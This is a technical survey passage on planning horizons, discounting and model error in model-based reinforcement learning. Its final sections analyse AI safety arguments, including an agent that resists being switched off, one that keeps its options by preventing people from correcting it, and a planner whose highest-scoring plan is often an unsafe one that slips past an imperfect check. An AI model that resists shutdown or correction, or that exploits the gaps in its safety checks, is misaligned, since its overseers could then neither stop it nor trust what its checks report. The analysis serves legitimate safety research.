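A search that ends after a fixed number of steps gives full weight to rewards up to the cutoff and none to later ones, whereas a lower discount factor reduces their weight gradually. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after ten steps, a planner with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of five steps, waits for the 10. A planner that searches only five steps ahead takes the 1, and would do so even if the later reward were a million. However, the cutoff also removes all of the model's errors beyond the fifth step, while the discount factor of 0.8 leaves about a third of the total weight there.

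### A perfect simulator with too few samples

Jiang and colleagues tested search depth on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover moves around a map, checks rocks with an unreliable sensor and collects the valuable ones. Their planner, UCT, had an accurate simulator. Before each action, it simulated a fixed number of trajectories from the current state, increasingly favoring the actions that had produced the most reward so far. It estimated each action's value by averaging over these trajectories, so the estimates were rough when there were few trajectories.

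UCT simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories at a time and searched up to 20 steps ahead, in episodes that usually last hundreds of steps. An intermediate depth earned the most reward at each number of trajectories, and this depth increased with the number of trajectories. For every combination of depth and number of trajectories, Jiang and colleagues retuned the constant that controls how much UCT explores, so a poor choice of constant is unlikely to explain the differences in reward.

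The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with search depth and soon exceeds any sampling budget. With ten actions per step, there are 10,000 sequences of four actions, so 5,000 trajectories can't try each of them even once. Trying every sequence of five actions once takes 100,000 trajectories. UCT samples promising branches more often and looks much further ahead along them, but most of the deeper branches still get few samples or none. A deeper search adds rewards from these poorly explored steps to the estimates for the first action, and the added noise can outweigh the benefit of looking further ahead. More computing time would remove this kind of error, but not the errors in a learned model.

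### Ending the search with a value estimate

A planner that adds a learned estimate V̂ of the value of the last state scores a sequence of H actions as

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V̂(s_H)

The depth determines only how much of the score comes from the model and how much from V̂.

The recursion behind the simulation lemma shows how the errors of the two combine. Let E be the largest error in V̂, and let δ and h again be the model's largest one-step error and the effective horizon. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, the error in a fixed policy's score is at most

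γ^H·E + (1 − γ^H)·D, with D = δ·h(h − 1)

D is the older simulation-lemma bound for a model used alone over the full horizon. As H grows, the bound moves steadily from E to D. The depth that minimizes the bound is therefore zero if E is smaller than D, and unlimited if D is smaller than E.

An intermediate depth can minimize the bound only if the model gets worse as the search goes on. This is likely in practice, because the first simulated step starts from a real state and later ones start from predicted states, which may be unlike anything in the training data. If δ_H is the model's error at step H, including that step lowers the bound as long as

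δ_H < E / (h(h − 1))

With γ = 0.99 and E = 20 (a fifth of the largest possible value), the limit is about 0.002, so the planner should keep searching while the model puts less than 0.2% of the probability on the wrong states. The limit is proportional to E, so a planner with a worse value estimate should search deeper with the same model.

### Model-predictive control

Planning again after every action keeps errors from building up over an episode. A planner that uses model-predictive control (MPC) repeats three steps:

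1. Starting from the current observation, search for the sequence of H actions with the best predicted score.
2. Execute only the first action.
3. Observe the result and return to step 1.

Spieler and Behnke (2026) point out in *Dream-MPC* that MPC finds plans that are only locally optimal up to the horizon, and that most leading methods therefore learn a value function to estimate the return beyond it.

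With MPC, the model's prediction for step 20 doesn't have to match where the agent actually is by then, but it can still affect the first action because the planner compares whole action sequences.

Replanning also doesn't correct the errors caused by a short planning horizon. In Georgiev and colleagues' example, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays at the start and a total penalty of 15 for going to the goal. If the planner counts only the penalties in the next H steps, the total for staying is H, so the robot stays whenever H is below 15. Because it hasn't moved, the next search gives the same result.

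### Two opposite results on planning depth

*HaM-World* tested its MPC planner by varying only the number of steps the planner looks ahead, normally six, in agents already trained for 100,000 steps. The table's last two columns give the model's squared prediction error when it simulates 5 or 20 steps without new observations.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return there | Return at 20 steps | Error at step 5 | Error at step 20 |
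|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 1.30 | 7.30 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | 1.88 | 9.45 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | 1.43 | 11.55 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | 2.36 | 14.05 |

The two tasks with the smaller errors at step 20 have the longer best horizons. These errors likely harm planning through the learned value at the end of each sequence. With a discount of 0.99 and constant rewards, that value would still make up 82% of the score at 20 steps, but the planner would evaluate it at a state that the model predicts much less accurately.

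Prediction error is probably not the whole explanation. Reacher has the largest error at step 20, but its return fell by only 16%, compared with 86% on Finger. The planner also sampled the same number of candidate sequences at every horizon, even though the search space is much larger at 20 steps. The gains from longer horizons on Cartpole and Cheetah are only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. Spieler and Behnke also found that looking further ahead lowered returns on some tasks, and suggested that the model may be inaccurate beyond the horizon used to train it.

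Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* that longer rollouts helped. Their planner controlled a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks that take an expert between 16 and 53 control steps. It received an image of the completed task and scored each action sequence by the distance, in the model's latent space, between that image and the closest predicted state. It used no learned value function. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task.

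| Steps simulated | Target | Without new observations | With MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completed task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | Completed task | 36% | 52% |
| 30, with the same computation as 5 | Completed task | – | 47% |
| 5 | Subgoals five steps ahead | – | 76% |

Model error explains little of the failure with short rollouts. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the real simulator but still searched only five steps ahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time for targets five steps away but only 41% of the time for targets 20 steps away, compared with 40% for the learned model at 20 steps. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions, but did not increase the distance at which the five-step planner could reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones.

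The planner failed because distance to a faraway goal is a poor guide to the next few actions. None of the candidate sequences gets close to the goal within five steps, so they all receive similar scores. A good sequence may even score worse at first, for example when the gripper has to move away from the target position to pick up an object. Nearby subgoals solve this problem, but Alrasheed and colleagues took theirs from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a planner would not normally have.

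### What the planner measures at the end of its search

A planner can even do worse with a more accurate model if the score is misleading. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of LeWM, one of the world models Tian and colleagues tested, on the TwoRoom navigation task. The planner always looked 25 environment steps ahead. In the table, a one-step error of 1 means the model's predictions are no more accurate than assuming nothing moves.

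| One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Accuracy helped with nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for reaching distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, agents using the other two models ended up farther from distant goals on average than an agent acting at random. The comparison doesn't prove that accuracy itself was harmful, because the least accurate model used one image as context while the others used three, and each model comes from only one training run.

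A follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), traced the failures to the planner's score, the squared latent distance between the predicted last state and the goal. In the most accurate version, this latent distance rises with true distance up to about 80 units, levels off, and falls slightly beyond about 120, in an arena roughly 190 units across. Moving away from a distant goal can therefore improve the score. The predictions remained useful far beyond the planning horizon, since their error at 75 steps was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

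Four versions of the model ranked in the same order by success with distant goals as by the quality of their latent distance, measured by how well it ranked true distances. The version with the most accurate predictions succeeded more often than the second most accurate (26% against 14%), so Singh's description of success as inversely ordered by prediction accuracy isn't quite right.

Singh then changed only the score. A small network was trained to predict how many frames separate two images from the same recorded episode, and the planner used this prediction as its cost. With the most accurate model, the success rate for goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%, matching the rate for goals 25 steps away, although the planner still looked only 25 steps ahead. If each step costs 1, the number of steps remaining is the future cost that a value function estimates. The network's predictions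 also reflected the extra time needed to cross between rooms: they were 24% higher for positions on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant positions in the same room.

The new score worked less well on the released version of LeWM, where it raised success only from 14% to 34%. That version's predicted states are less like the representations of real images, which made the network's estimates less reliable. A simpler score, the distance between positions decoded from the latent states, reached 70%. All these results come from one simple environment.

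The best search depth in these studies depends on what information the planner has when the rollout stops. *HaM-World* has rewards during the rollout and a learned value at the end, so six steps can be enough and further steps add error. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner has only a distance that becomes uninformative when the goal is out of reach, so it has to simulate nearly all the way to the goal. Singh's second score supplies the missing value estimate, which removes the need for a deeper search. Replanning does not make up for short rollouts. In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, new observations added 7 percentage points with five-step rollouts and 16 with thirty-step rollouts.

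### Short rollouts for training a policy

For agents that use their model only for training, the counterpart of search depth is the length of the simulated rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced MBPO, made an influential case for keeping them short. Many earlier methods started each rollout at the beginning of the task, so only a rollout as long as the task could cover all of it. Because errors compound over long rollouts, researchers tested those methods on shortened versions of the benchmarks. MBPO starts its rollouts from states visited in the real environment, which lets short rollouts cover every stage of a task.

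The argument compares two errors. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's one-step error in the states that the current policy visits. For rollouts of k steps, the paper's bound simplifies to

return in the environment ≥ return estimated with rollouts − 2·R_max·h·( h·γ^k·ε_π + k·ε_m )

The first term in the brackets arises because the starting states come from the old policy. It shrinks as the rollouts get longer and the current policy chooses more of the actions. The second term is the accumulated model error. Extending the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps reduces the first term by γ^k·ε_π and increases the second by ε_m, so the extra step is worthwhile if ε_m is less than γ^k·ε_π.

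An earlier bound in the same paper used only the model's error on the old policy's data and added 2ε_π for the change of policy. Up to a common factor, each extra rollout step then adds at least 2ε_π to the bound and removes at most ε_π. The best rollout length is therefore always zero, which means not using the model at all.

The paper therefore measured how the error grew as the policy changed. Models trained on more data had lower errors on that data and lost less accuracy as the policy moved away from it. A low enough ε_m justifies rollouts of more than zero steps. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m is 90% of ε_π, and 69 steps if it is half of ε_π. These lengths are only illustrative because the bound is loose. With ε_π = 0.1, ε_m = 0.05 and R_max = 1, it allows a shortfall of about 1,690 at 69 steps, although no return can exceed 100.

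An agent that maximized only the rewards within short rollouts would be short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes the extreme case, in which the policy takes no account of the future. MBPO avoids short-sightedness by learning a value function from the simulated transitions, but it then depends on the estimated values of the states where the rollouts end.

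### The edge-of-reach problem

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset may never correct some of those estimates. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

Suppose the data cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, the agent can move one position per step, and rollouts last five steps. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step. Training uses the estimated value of position 15 to update the value of position 14, but never updates the value of position 15 because no rollout includes an action taken there. If the estimate for position 15 is too high, the agent learns to go there and the error spreads to the values of earlier positions.

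The error can also grow with each update, because a neural network that raises its estimate for position 14 tends to raise it for 15 too. If the estimate for 15 stays 5% above the one for 14, each update with a discount of 0.99 multiplies the estimate for 14 by about 1.04. At that rate, the estimate for 14 grows from 1 to 100 million in fewer than 500 updates.

Sims and colleagues showed the problem by replacing the learned model with the environment's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. Existing methods then failed completely on most of the tasks the team tried from D4RL, the collection of robot datasets that Hu and colleagues used. These methods subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, and with a perfect model the penalty is zero.

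Sims and colleagues also looked for signs of model exploitation in ordinary training with a learned model. The simulated rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated value estimates, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. In a small test environment, correcting the value estimates only at edge-of-reach states was enough to make training work.

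Shortening the rollouts introduces an error unrelated to the model's accuracy. Uncertainty penalties may have worked largely because they also discouraged the agent from seeking edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL, lowers uncertain value estimates directly and still works when the model is perfect. An agent that keeps collecting real data should be less vulnerable to this error, since it can visit a state it overvalues and start later rollouts from there.

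### Long rollouts from a fixed dataset

Another remedy is to make the rollouts much longer. NEUBAY, a method introduced by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps. Its value estimates combine H simulated rewards with a learned value weighted by γ^H. With a discount of 0.99, the learned value keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Longer rollouts therefore reduce the dependence on learned values without discounting distant rewards more heavily. The multi-step returns in Park and colleagues' experiments have the same effect, but they use rewards from recorded data instead of a model.

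Ni and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing unfamiliar actions, because such penalties can prevent an agent from finding better ones. In their example, one slot machine pays out half the time, and the dataset contains nothing about a second machine. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always plays the familiar machine. Without a penalty, it can try the other one briefly and stay with it if it pays more. But the penalty also guards against overestimated values, and long rollouts are meant to do that instead.

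On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods that do use such safeguards, and it set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. If model error were the main problem, one would expect short rollouts to work better than long ones.

But NEUBAY also has other protections against model error. It trains an ensemble of models and uses one for each rollout, so exploiting one model's errors doesn't help the policy in rollouts from models that don't share them. The policy also uses the episode's history to choose actions, so it can adapt if the environment behaves unexpectedly. Short rollouts failed even with these features, so the features can't explain why length helped, but they may partly explain why long rollouts did so little harm.

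NEUBAY ends a rollout when its models are too uncertain about the next step, much as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model is reliable. NEUBAY's long rollouts are therefore evidence against a short fixed limit, but not against stopping where predictions become unreliable.

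## Choosing the horizon without access to the true environment

An agent can't find the best planning discount directly, because calculating the planning loss requires the true environment. It can't use its learned model instead, because the plan made with the task's own discount always scores highest there. The theoretical bounds are too loose to guide the choice, and the safe-horizon formula requires the model's largest error, which the agent doesn't know.

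Many published results avoid the problem by comparing settings in the true environment. For example, Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset, based on how well the final policy performed in the true environment. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Such results show how well a method can do with good settings, but not whether someone with only the dataset could find those settings.

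### Cross-validation

Jiang and colleagues suggest k-fold cross-validation, a standard way to choose such settings in supervised learning:

1. Break the recorded trajectories into single transitions and divide these at random into k equal folds.
2. Fit a validation model to one fold and a training model to all the others.
3. For each candidate γ, compute the policy that is optimal in the training model under γ.
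4. Calculate the policy's value in the validation model under γ_eval, averaged over all states.
5. Repeat this with each fold as the validation fold, and choose the γ with the highest average value.

Using γ_eval in step 4 is essential. If each policy were scored with its own γ, higher discounts would tend to win simply because they give later rewards more weight.

In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of three fixed discounts on random MDPs, three-fold cross-validation came close to the best of the three at every dataset size. This is encouraging, but the tasks were small and the data covered them fairly evenly.

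The values in step 4 are biased because they depend nonlinearly on the estimated probabilities. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays in some state, which it does with probability 0.9 at each step, and nothing after it leaves. With γ_eval = 0.99, the state's true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or 9.2. If the validation fold has five transitions from that state, the estimated probability of staying is correct on average. But there is a 59% chance that the agent stayed in all five, and the validation model then gives a value of 100. The average estimate is 61. An alternative that always gives a reward of 0.2 per step has a value of 20, so it is better, but the validation model ranks it lower 59% of the time.

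The bias shrinks faster than the random error as the data grow, but the folds can be very small. Five trajectories of ten steps leave about 17 transitions per fold for the 20 state-action pairs in Jiang and colleagues' MDPs, so roughly 40% of the pairs have no validation data. The training model is also fitted to only two thirds of the data, so the discount that suits it may be slightly too low for a model fitted to all of it.

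Cross-validation can't detect errors that the training and validation models share. If the dataset contains no examples of some action, both models use the same default, and a policy that relies on that default does as well in validation as in training. Cross-validation also fails to reveal errors that arise when both models merge states that differ, or when the data are wrong, as with the mislabeled positions in Tian and colleagues' Wall task.

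Importance sampling, one of the options listed in *On overfitting and asymptotic bias in batch reinforcement learning with partial observability* (2017), is an alternative that needs no validation model. It averages the recorded returns, giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate policy would be likely to produce. The amount of data it needs grows quickly with the horizon. If the data come from random choices between two actions, a ten-step trajectory matches a given deterministic policy at every step with probability 1/1,024, so a set of 50 trajectories has only about a 5% chance of containing a match.

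*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) proposes comparing learned value functions directly on held-out data. This doesn't determine which γ to use, because value functions with different discounts estimate different quantities. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) still described effective model selection for fixed datasets as an open question.

The choice is easier when the data include correct decisions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a reward function from an expert's behavior, so it can compare a candidate policy with the expert's held-out actions. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used cross-validation to choose among 20 discounts on four tasks. The chosen discounts did consistently better than the original, higher discount, and about as well as discounts picked by comparison with the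 best policy learnable from all the expert data.

### Simulation lengths that depend on the state

A single horizon has to suit every state, even if the model is accurate in some and poor in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, vary the number of simulated steps by state. Their method, AdaMVE, trains a value function on targets that add up h simulated rewards and use the learned value for the rest . The method has three steps:

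1. For each real transition, measure the distance between the next state and the model's prediction of it.
2. Treat this distance as a reward, and use TD learning to estimate its discounted total E(s, h) over the next h steps from state s.
3. Calculate the training target for every h from 0 to some maximum, and average these targets with weights proportional to exp(−E(s, h)/τ).

The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the error grows. With τ = 0.01, a maximum of five steps and an error of 0.01 per step, the average simulation length is about 0.6 steps, ignoring discounting. With a perfect model it is 2.5 steps, because all lengths get equal weight. Xiao and colleagues use gradual weights instead of a fixed cutoff because they prove that E(s, h) bounds the error in the target only up to an unknown constant.

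In a four-room maze, Xiao and colleagues used a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. AdaMVE learned to simulate almost no steps in the fourth room and learned the task faster than an agent without a model. Training with five simulated steps everywhere diverged.

AdaMVE did not improve on the baselines in control tasks where the agent learned the model at the same time, probably because the model's errors kept changing. It outperformed all the baselines once Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors. AdaMVE also can't estimate the model's error in a region until the agent has collected real transitions there.

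### Longer horizons from related tasks

An agent that faces a series of similar tasks can use earlier ones to improve its model of the current one, and can then plan further ahead. *POMRL* averages the transition frequencies from all earlier tasks and uses the result as a prior:

T̂ = α × (average over earlier tasks) + (1 − α) × (frequencies in the current task), with α = 1 / (σ²(1 + 1/t)·m + 1)

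Here t is the task number, m is the number of samples of each action in each state, and σ is the most that any probability can differ from its average across tasks. The prior gets over 99.9% of the weight when m = 5 and σ = 0.01, but about 9% when m = 1,000 and σ = 0.1. Unlike the uniform prior in Rathnam and colleagues' state-action-specific method, this prior contains information about the environment.

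In a test with 15 similar random MDPs and m = 5, the discount factor with the lowest planning loss rose from below 0.5 in the early tasks to above 0.7 in the later ones. When the tasks were less similar (σ = 0.047), the best discount factor stayed near 0.5 and the loss hardly improved.

Those discounts come from the true MDPs, so *POMRL* also proposes rules that an agent could apply itself. One of them minimizes a simplified bound on the planning loss, which gives

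γ = (1 − C)/(1 + C), where C ≈ (σ + 1/√m)/√t for very similar tasks

With m = 5 and σ = 0.01, γ rises from 0.37 in the first task to 0.79 in the fifteenth. The paper sets γ to 1 once C is below 1/2. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula's value still minimizes the simplified bound.

The paper then adds an offset of 0.25 to 0.5 to γ. The resulting schedule did almost as well as choosing the best discount for each task in hindsight, and far better than always using γ_eval. But the range for the offset came from losses measured in the true MDPs, so the test doesn't show that an agent could have set up the rule without access to them.

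The other rule is γ = 1 − 1/n^(1/5), where n is an effective sample size that includes data from earlier tasks. Under this rule, γ rises slowly with n, reaching 0.5 at n = 32 and 0.9 at n = 100,000. The rule did about as well as the best fixed discount. Both tests used a simulator that supplied the same number of samples for every action in every state.

### A learned discount for each state

In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to choose a discount for each state, usually between 0.9 and 0.999. Their agents learn without a model, so the discount limits the effect of errors in the value function.

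Training this network to minimize the TD error, r + γ(s)·V(s′) − V(s), doesn't work because the network can reduce the error by giving V(s′) less weight. On a navigation task, the discounts fell to about 0.91 in nearly every state. Wang and colleagues also tried a form of cross-validation, training the value function on half of each batch and the discount on the other half. The average discount was 0.9, the lowest allowed, on all three tasks where they report it. Held-out data didn't help because the TD error, unlike the score in Jiang and colleagues' procedure, doesn't measure how much reward a policy earns under the task's own discount.

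AdaGamma instead compares the one-step estimate with a five-step return G, calculated with a separate reference discount. It adjusts γ(s) to bring r + γ(s)·V(s′) close to G. Leaving out limits and regularization, the solution for a single transition is

γ(s) = (G − r) / V(s′)

If r = 1 and G = 98, the discount is 0.97 when V(s′) = 100 and 0.92 when V(s′) = 105. The network thus lowers the discount when the next state's estimated value is high compared with the five-step return.

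The table gives average rewards for agents trained with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control. The best fixed discount is the best one Wang and colleagues tried on each task.

| Task | Fixed at 0.99 | Best fixed discount | Held-out TD error | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 | 616 | 6,908 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 | 1,399 | 4,130 |
| Navigation | 27.8 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 28.3 |

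AdaGamma clearly beats the best fixed discount only on Humanoid; on the other two tasks, its advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. A simpler rule that lowers the discount where two value estimates disagree scored 6,606 on Humanoid, so much of the gain there doesn't depend on AdaGamma's training objective.

AdaGamma also has settings to choose, such as the number of steps in its returns. On the navigation task, it reduced the average safety cost from 53 to 29 with five-step returns, but the cost was 56 with ten steps and 58 with twenty. In a four-week trial with about a million users of the JD Logistics platform, AdaGamma's coupon recommendations led to more orders per user than standard SAC's, with almost the same spending on coupons.

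### Penalizing uncertainty instead

A planner can also keep the task's full horizon and avoid parts of the model that are uncertain. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, are early examples for fixed datasets. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ is the strength of the penalty. MOReL changes the model to discourage the agent from leaving regions that the data cover.

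The uncertainty estimate usually comes from an ensemble of models trained separately on the same data, which tend to disagree where data are scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties as based on this disagreement. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original MOPO instead used the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicted for the next state. This can also penalize actions whose outcomes are random but well understood.

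A penalty can protect against errors about the near future, whereas a lower discount factor can make their effects worse. Suppose a familiar route leads to a reward of 10 after 20 steps, while the model wrongly predicts that an untried action earns 5 immediately. With γ = 0.99, the familiar route is worth 8.2, so the planner takes it. With γ = 0.9, the route is worth only 1.2, so the planner picks the untried action. A penalty above 3.8 on that action would prevent the mistake even with γ = 0.9.

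Pessimism makes most sense when the agent can't collect more data. If it can, it is often better off being optimistic about uncertain actions because trying them provides information, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The penalty's strength must also be chosen without the true environment. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) found that five-fold cross-validation gave a nearly optimal strength in simulations, but the simulations involved one-off decisions, where errors can't build up over a horizon.

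In longer tasks, the right penalty strength depends heavily on the dataset. Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept its other settings the same. The table gives average scores, excluding tasks where the method had no success.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
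| Adroit (robot hand) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison probably favors λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without a penalty. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. A penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54 to 106, while strong penalties significantly worsened results on six of eight low-quality datasets.

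Without a penalty, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Pessimism therefore seems most useful when the data come from a reasonably good policy that tried few alternatives.

The method in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids an uncertainty penalty. It samples simulated transitions from an ensemble of models and gives more weight to those that agree with the current value estimates. Lin and colleagues report better results than leading methods on standard benchmarks. The method still penalizes departures from a reference policy and limits how much each update can change the policy. The weighting could favor models that share the value function's errors.

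### Matching the method to the available information

The methods need different information, which often decides the choice between them:

| Method | Information it needs | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Held-out data on the actions that candidate policies would take | Small tasks with evenly spread data |
| AdaMVE | Real transitions from each region | Models that are accurate only in some regions |
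| POMRL | Data from earlier tasks and an estimate of their similarity | Many related tasks with little data each |
| AdaGamma | Recorded sequences of several steps | Learning without a model, when value errors vary by state |
| Uncertainty penalty | An uncertainty estimate that is high where the model is wrong | Fixed datasets from a fairly good policy with few alternatives |

If limited trials in the true environment are safe and practical, testing a few candidate policies there avoids the bias of a validation model. Suppose the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, and two policies differ by 5 on average. Running each policy for about 32 episodes makes that difference twice its standard error, regardless of how many states the task has.

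## Safety arguments that assume a faithful planner

Many arguments about AI safety assume a faithful planner, one that returns the optimal policy for its stated objective in its model. Some use this assumption to predict danger, and others use it to derive guarantees. A planner with a shortened horizon violates the assumption because its policy is optimal for a different problem. Most works that make these arguments do not discuss such planners, so the consequences are largely inferred.

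### Predicting behavior from an objective

One common argument predicts what an agent will do from what it maximizes. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a statistical tendency for power-seeking to be optimal under a wide range of objectives. In its example, an AI system that manages a supply chain lines up backup suppliers, keeps its own computing resources and resists shutdown at critical times. It does these things because they help it run the supply chain, not because it wants power.

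The strength of this incentive depends on the discount. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operators will switch it off after 20 steps unless it gives up 5 units of reward now to prevent them. The rewards it would lose by being switched off are worth γ²⁰/(1 − γ), which is 82 for γ = 0.99 but only 1.2 for γ = 0.9. An optimal planner therefore resists when γ = 0.99 but not when γ = 0.9. If the task's discount is 0.99 and the designers have lowered the planning discount to 0.9 to reduce overfitting, a prediction based on the stated objective will be wrong. A weaker incentive remains, since the planner would still resist if it had to give up less than 1.2 to do so.

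The discount also affects which situations count as powerful. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, use a measure of power that averages over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [ highest possible value from s under R and γ − R(s) ]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If an agent can immediately choose between two places to stay forever, its power is 0.67 at any discount factor γ. If it must first pass through ten states but can then choose among nine places, its power is 0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰. The nine distant options therefore give a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) more power than the two immediate ones, at 0.86, but give a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.9) less, at 0.64.

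The argument still works if it starts from the problem the planner actually solves. When the planner uses a lower discount factor, Rathnam and colleagues' equivalence lets us also describe that problem as planning with the task's own discount factor in a model with occasional random moves. Backup suppliers are worth less in such a model because a random move can cut their benefits short. For a search that stops after a fixed number of rounds, there may be no such description to write down in advance. We can always find an objective afterwards, since any policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards only its own actions, but such an objective gives us no new predictions.

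Even the correct discount is not enough to predict how careful an agent will be. Turner and colleagues study an agent that doesn't know its true objective until a human reveals it, which happens with probability p at each step. Until then, its best policy maximizes

R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average optimal value from s)

with a discount of (1 − p)γ. For p = 1/11 and γ = 0.99, this discount is 0.9, the same as for the regularized planner. But the second term in R′ also rewards the agent for remaining able to pursue other objectives, for example by not breaking furniture on its way across a room. Lowering the discount to reduce overfitting does not add this term. The term has risks of its own, because an agent that shares its environment with people may preserve its options by preventing them from correcting it.

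Inferring an objective from behavior is unreliable too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking in the true environment. An observer who sees the agent choose the worse policy therefore can't tell from that choice alone whether its objective or its model is wrong.

A more basic objection is that a trained agent may not be maximizing its reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that treating rewards as goals can be misleading, because rewards in training may only reinforce whatever computation led to them. Observed behavior can be evidence of resource-seeking whether or not the agents are faithful planners. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites agents that earned points only for hiding from or finding each other, yet learned to seize movable blocks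 and lock them in place.

### Checking plans inside a model

Other arguments aim to show that a system is safe by checking its plans before it acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to equip AI systems with quantitative guarantees built from three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
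- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not.

The specification for a system that screens synthetic DNA orders might require it to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from black-box simulators learned from data up to models verified against the laws of physics, and verifiers from informal tests up to proofs short enough for people to read. In their view, a strong guarantee requires a verifier that can at least quantify how much of the system's possible behavior it has not covered.

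A proof that a plan is safe depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proven to meet the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

The value of ε also has to hold for the plan that the planner selects, and predictions are least trustworthy for plans selected for their high predicted scores. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are unsafe but score higher than all the rest. A check approves every safe plan and approves each unsafe one with probability 1%, independently of the others. On average it approves one unsafe plan, so a randomly chosen approved plan has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe. But the planner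 chooses the approved plan with the highest score, which is unsafe 63% of the time.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that a measurable proxy for harm in a specification may match people's judgments in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimizes for it. They conclude that specifications may have to be very accurate when the system is good at planning. Extending this warning to the world model is an inference, but the experiments on model exploitation support it.

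### Checks that do not depend on the planner's choice

A guarantee that covers every possible plan avoids the selection problem, because it holds whichever plan the planner picks. The overlap argument behind Lobel and Parr's bound gives one. If the model's largest one-step error is δ, then for any plan

probability of harm within n steps ≤ predicted probability + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

With δ = 0.0001, a plan that looks perfectly safe over 100 steps has at most a 1% chance of causing harm. But δ is hard to establish because it has to cover every state that any plan might reach, and the planner can't compute it from its own model.

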